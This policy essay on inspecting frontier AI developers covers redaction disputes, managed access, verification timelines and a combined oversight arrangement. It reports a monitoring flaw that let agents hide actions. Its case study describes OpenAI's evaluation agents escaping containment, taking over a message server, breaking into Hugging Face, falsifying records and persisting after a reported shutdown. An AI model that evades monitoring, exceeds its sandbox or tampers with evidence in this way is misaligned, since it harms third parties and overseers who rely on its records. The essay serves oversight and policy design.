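METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest test so far of a redaction clause. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

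Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing the details could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers needed that analysis to judge whether the acceleration would continue.

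The redactions did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluations, so it does not show how Anthropic will apply the "narrow" categories it promised in October, which will not be narrow if Anthropic redacts as much again.

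OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had much worse terms. The evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose whether it had. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Under these terms, readers cannot tell whether a summary is complete or omits the most important finding. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is a clear improvement.

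A right to dispute redactions does not cover evidence that the company never included. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on private evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. The agreement should let evaluators disclose that important evidence is missing, regardless of who removed it or when.

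METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but it cannot show readers the passage that would prove its point. An appeal would work better if a third party with clearance could read the passage and decide within, say, ten days. American judges do something similar when they privately read documents the government refuses to release. To prevent delay, the evaluators should be free to publish on a fixed date with the disputed passages blacked out, and restore them if they win the appeal. The regulator, if there is one, should get the full report regardless of the outcome.

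Publishing the findings may also change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if developers don't give the findings much weight in their decisions. An agreement can at least require the developer to answer each finding in writing and to let the evaluators check any fix before calling the problem solved.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

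Redaction protects a secret after an inspector has seen it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, through rules called managed access. The inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the result does not reveal a company's recipe. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

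In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. AI agreements should copy this duty. Anthropic could still withhold its architecture, but if a safety question depended on the architecture, the company would have to find another way to answer it. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules have been tested only in exercises.

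Random selection is likely to catch common violations but often misses rare ones. If 5% of a company's training runs broke a rule, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 79% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95³⁰). If only one of 500 runs broke the rule, the chance would be 6%. Inspectors should therefore be able to check runs that look suspicious as well as those selected at random.

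Having inspectors work on the developer's premises prevents most copying. During OpenAI's pilot, the company escorted both evaluators and gave them devices that never left the site. But inspectors can remember what they read, and a company that owns the computers they use can log their searches. The EU's rules let the Commission forbid such logging. A contract could also forbid it, or let inspectors use a machine that both sides have examined.

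Keeping inspectors apart addresses the risk that they will pass on secrets they remember. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A stricter version would isolate inspectors until the secret had lost its value, as China does by keeping the people who write its university entrance exam in a secure place until students have sat it. Exam writers know when their isolation will end, but a training method might stay valuable for a year or more, and few engineers would accept isolation for that long. A temporary ban on working for other developers is more realistic, although it would make recruitment harder.

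Some tests can be designed to give inspectors only a limited answer. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure a sealed container of weapons plutonium and show only a green or red light. The inspectors would learn whether the contents met an agreed description without seeing measurements that could reveal the design of a warhead.

Baker and colleagues describe an AI equivalent. The developer would declare the code and data used to produce a model. To check the declaration, sensors at the data centre would record power use, or devices on the network would record traffic between the chips. A small group of computers secured by both sides would then rerun parts of the training to see whether they matched the declaration, and run agreed tests on the model. In the strictest design, the inspectors would receive only the results.

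This could eventually let China verify a claim about an American model without seeing its weights, but nobody can rely on it yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and the strongest network devices would need redesigned hardware. Inspectors also have to limit the number of questions, because each answer reveals more information, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Most importantly, a positive result shows only that a model passed the test the parties chose, so the model could still be dangerous if the test was poor.

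Limited answers work best for checking factual claims, such as how much compute a training run used. They are a poor way to inspect governance, because a good inspector often learns most from answers that raise unexpected questions.

### What a contract can supply

A contract can cover most of the clauses for as long as the company wants to cooperate, but it cannot bind a government. For example, American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so a foreign inspector might need a licence to see what the company had agreed to show. A contract also cannot make lying to an inspector a crime. The table lists an early warning sign for each clause, which is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

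| Clause | First sign of failure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| People | The company rejects a qualified inspector without giving a reason | Contract; a treaty for foreign inspectors |
| Documents | Inspectors learn of an incident from the press | Contract; a law to punish false or destroyed records |
| Model | Staff mention a model or training run that is not on the inspectors' list | Contract; a law if the company refuses |
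| Computing site | Declared jobs no longer match chip and power records | Contract with the site's owner, or a law; a treaty for foreign inspectors |
| Notice | Logs have a gap just after a request | Contract for routine requests; a law or treaty for unwelcome ones |
| Interviews | Several employees give the same answer in the same words | Contract for access; a law against retaliation |
| Redaction | Conclusions remain but the evidence for them disappears | Contract; a law to give the regulator the full text |
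| Publication | The agreed date passes while the company is still reviewing the report | Contract |
| Appeal | The company ignores a decision, or evaluators stop disputing redactions | Contract for arbitration; a law to make a regulator's decision binding |

The last sign is easy to misread. Evaluators might stop objecting because the company has become more open, or because they want it to renew their contract. Comparing the number of objections with the amount of redacted evidence would help to show which reason applies.

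Until there is a law, the agreement also needs a clause on how it ends. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, and OpenAI has described all four agreements only as a first phase. A company that disliked the results could decline a second assessment. The agreement should therefore require several months' notice before either side withdraws, keep the archive intact, and let the evaluators publish a final report that explains why access ended.

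## Two cases run through each arrangement

The first case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which is the best-documented failure that an inspector of frontier AI might have prevented. It began with one company's mistakes. The second case is a government that cheats on an agreement, which is a harder problem for an inspector. This case is hypothetical because governments have not yet made an AI agreement that one of them could break.

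### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's incident report attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and gives this sequence of events.

- **12–26 May:** Agents in training runs began leaving one another messages on an internal server, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both.
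- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation. They advised that it did not have to stop.
- **5–7 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
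- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
- **19–21 July:** Another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next.
- **23–29 July:** Staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models. Six days later they found another version still in use.

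In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

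OpenAI had two good chances to prevent the break-in. If it had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, it would have had two weeks to find out what the agents were doing. By 5 July it knew they had taken over a server, but restarted the evaluations within two days. The leaders handling that incident apparently did not know what another team had seen in May.

Signs also appeared outside the company. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers later attributed 14,666 edits to them, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

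### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings. It also invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who published their own report. On 29 July, the three researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions covered how the agents behaved and reasoned, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. The public explanation for letting the evaluation continue on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

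The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own staff from accessing. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for earlier incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

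Wijk and colleagues took no fee. They stand by their conclusions, but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Any investigation that needs an invitation has this serious weakness. A reader commenting on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wants investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggests that the law require this for incidents above a set severity.

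The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked. Agents had regained control of the message server by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its contents. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out. Inspectors therefore need logs that neither the company nor its agents can change.

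### The breach under each arrangement

**Private auditors.** In July, private investigators arrived after the damage was done and could not order anything to stop. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the messages in May, but only if their contract covered the relevant training runs. An annual audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, could easily have missed a problem that went from the first message to the break-in in two months.

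**The American authorities.** California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach may well have fallen outside that definition, which New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require serious harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even when an incident is reportable, the report needs to include little more than a date and a short summary.

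Even with a wider definition, a 15-day deadline counted from the June alert would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The proposed FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Under another proposal, resident federal examiners could have seen the alert the same day.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Police could have entered OpenAI's offices and seized records with a warrant, but they would have needed evidence of a crime to get one. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the law on computer misuse is less clear when no human directed the attack. The government had no law written to halt a dangerous test. The commerce secretary's proposed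 power under the FRONTIER Act might not have helped either, because officials might not have seen the June alert as a sign of imminent catastrophe.

**The European Union.** OpenAI told the European Commission about the breach before announcing it on 21 July, officials said in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. But the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. With them, it could have taken GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, off the European market. That would not have stopped the research model, because it was never on sale.

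*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable under the Act but that future breaches may not be. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests under real-world conditions. That might support the Commission's view that the Act applies once a model escapes, but OpenAI would presumably reply that it never intended a real-world test.

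**International bodies.** Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW had any role. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have prevented the breach by banning the training of models this large. If a treaty allowed such models, inspectors who only measured training runs could have missed a hacking test. The narrower body that 400 scientists proposed in October fits this case better, because it would deal with containment and incidents. International auditors of national regulators could have warned beforehand that the United States had no binding federal rules, but they could not have stopped the evaluation.

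No single finding was likely to satisfy all three capitals. Washington would probably believe its own agencies, and perhaps METR. Brussels wanted more than the companies' accounts, and kept asking questions after METR had published. Beijing would have most reason to believe a team that included Chinese engineers, but Washington would be very unlikely to give them access to an American model this good at hacking.

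OpenAI ordered every halt itself, but it did not find the last version still in use until nine days after it had linked the attack to its own agents. A regulator that ordered a halt would have to check that the company had found every copy.

### A suspected training run

Suppose a state has promised to declare all large training runs. It has declared that one data centre, with computing power equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, only answers users' questions. The site uses about 100 MW, based on the rough figure of 10 MW per 10,000 chips in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). On the twentieth day of a 60-day run, an informant tells a foreign government that the site is secretly training a new model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the whole run would use at least 480 times the computing that their treaty allows.

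Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, but knowing what the chips inside are doing is much harder. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five sources of evidence that need no consent from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy use, customs records and financial records. The state could disguise its energy use, buy through shell companies or keep the project's staff very small.

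Software can identify training with 95% accuracy from power use and network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but only when the data centre's owner cooperates. Even at that accuracy, most of the sites it flagged could be innocent. If 20 of 1,000 data centres were training in secret, and the software correctly classified 95% of those sites and 95% of the rest, it would flag 19 guilty sites and 49 innocent ones. A flag could therefore justify a visit but not a penalty.

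Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but the wait for a visit would vary a lot between arrangements. The estimates below assume 14 days to reach a finding wherever the model for an arrangement sets no deadline.

- **An existing agency** would need new powers. If it copied the OPCW's timetable for challenge inspections, inspectors could wait five days to enter the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 84 hours for the inspection and 30 days for the final report, so the finding could take 39 days. The run would end about a day later.
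- **A new agency** under Scher and colleagues' draft would give the state five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors. Allowing a day for the vote, the visit would come after seven days and the finding after 21. If the suspected state were the United States or China, it could veto the visit. Permanent monitoring of large sites, which the draft also intends, would avoid the wait.
- **Auditors of national regulators** would visit the regulator, not the data centre. With 30 days to arrange the visit, three weeks in the country (as in the FATF's review of Canada) and 30 days to write the report, they would need 81 days. The run would be over, and they would have judged only the regulator.
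- **A regional body** with Euratom's powers could enter a member's site at once, or after about three days if it needed a court order. It would then need 17 days in all. The AI Office has no such power over data centres.
- **A national government** could enter a site on its own territory the same day, but here it is also the suspect. A foreign government could study its intelligence for two weeks and reach a conclusion without a visit. It might be unable to publish the evidence without exposing the informant.
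- **Private auditors** already working at the site could start that day and finish in 14 days if their contract covered the chips. A secret government project would probably have no such contract, and the state could expel them.

Fourteen days may be optimistic, because Wasil and colleagues think inspectors will probably need chips that log their own activity. H100 chips already have counters that could help, but these were not built to resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and another four years to install enough of them. So for at least the next five years, many visits might end without a clear answer.

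In the table, E marks an answer that depends on powers or contracts in place in early December 2026, and P marks one that needs a new law or treaty. The last column is a judgement about both cases.

| | Told of the breach | Could enter and read evidence | Could order a halt | Suspected run: visit, then finding | Who would probably believe the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agency | No (E) | No (E) | No (E) | 5 days, 39 days (P) | Brussels; the others only if they had accepted the new powers |
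| New agency | Through an incident register (P) | Its inspectors (P) | Only if the treaty says so (P) | 7 days, 21 days, unless vetoed (P) | All three, if American and Chinese inspectors took part |
| Audit of regulators | At the next audit (P) | The national regulator only (P) | The national regulator only (P) | No site visit; 81 days (P) | Brussels, as a judgement on the regulator |
| Regional body | Before the public (E) | Documents and models on sale, not premises (E) | Sales only (E) | 3 days, 17 days inside the region (P); no visit outside it (E) | Brussels |
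| National government | No clear duty in July (E); within 72 hours (P) | Police with a warrant (E); resident examiners (P) | No law written for it (E); commerce secretary (P) | No visit abroad; 14 days from intelligence (E) | Its own capital, and perhaps its allies |
| Private auditors | When the company chose to tell them (E) | As far as the contract allows (E) | No (E) | Same day, 14 days, if under contract (E) | Washington, and partly Brussels |

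### A combined arrangement

The slow arrangements and the ones with little authority fail in different cases, so a combination could do better. Private teams would work inside each developer all year. A national authority would license them, assign them to developers, and pay them from a common fund. It could also order a halt. International auditors would check each national authority every year. The international body would also keep a right of special inspection, so it could send its own team to any site on its own evidence unless three-quarters of its council voted against the inspection.

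In the Hugging Face case, the private team would have had 72 hours to report the June alert. The authority might still have let the evaluation continue, as OpenAI's own staff did. The restart on 7 July was a better opportunity to intervene. By then, everyone involved would have known that agents had taken over a server, and the authority could have required proof that the agents were contained before letting the evaluations resume.

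Resident teams would also reduce reliance on companies to look for their own failures. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs, apparently because of OpenAI's breach, and found three intrusions into other organisations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that other developers' silence does not show they have had no similar incidents.

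The special inspection helps most with the suspected training run. The council would have 12 hours to object, travel would take a day, and the state would have 24 hours to admit the team, so inspectors would arrive in less than three days. They could report after about 17 days, with more than three weeks of the run left. No single government could veto the visit, and none would have to make a public accusation. Inspectors could compare their findings with the private team's earlier chip counts and power readings, although they should treat these cautiously because the suspected state had licensed the team.

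The host state could still refuse entry. The international body could then report that the site was unverified, but it could not force its way in. A state could also split the work among twenty sites of 5,000 chips each. Satellites might miss these sites, and special inspection is of little use if nobody knows where to send the team. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could place only 15% at specific sites. They conclude that hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner, enough for several hidden projects of this size.

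### What the combination adds in cost and confusion

The combination would need roughly 70 to 80 more people than a single inspectorate, or $35 million to $40 million a year at $500,000 per person. Teams of six at six to twelve developers would need 36 to 72 people, compared with 12 to 60 resident inspectors in the earlier staffing estimate. Auditing ten national authorities would take about 27 more, and two special inspection teams of 15 would take 30. The extra staff would nearly double the size of the smallest inspectorate but add only about 7% to the largest.

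Computing could cost more than the extra salaries. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days to analyse the agents' records. At that rate, one resident team would use nearly $15 million worth in a 220-day working year, though it would need far less in most weeks. OpenAI provided the computing free, but the fund should pay for an inspector's computing so that the inspector does not have to rely on the company it is inspecting.

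The harder problem is that each body could assume another was dealing with a danger. The private team might have reported the June alert and considered its job done. The authority might have accepted OpenAI's assurance that the evaluation was under control, and the international auditors might not have seen the file until the following year. If the agents then broke out, all three could say they had followed their procedures.

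The rules should therefore require one named official at the national authority to decide whether to order a halt, and to record the decision and the reasons for it within 24 hours of a report. The private team should be able to pause an evaluation until the official decides. This would sometimes hold up harmless work, but a day's delay does little harm compared with a break-in at another company.

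Responsibility would be less clear when findings conflicted. If a special inspection found a secret training run at a site that a private team had approved, the national authority would have to decide whether to withdraw the team's licence, and that authority might belong to the government that had ordered the run. The international body should be able to reject the team's reports without waiting for the authority to act. The international body would also need a secure record of who had seen which secrets. Without one, a developer would struggle to tell whether a leak came from the private team, the authority or the international body.
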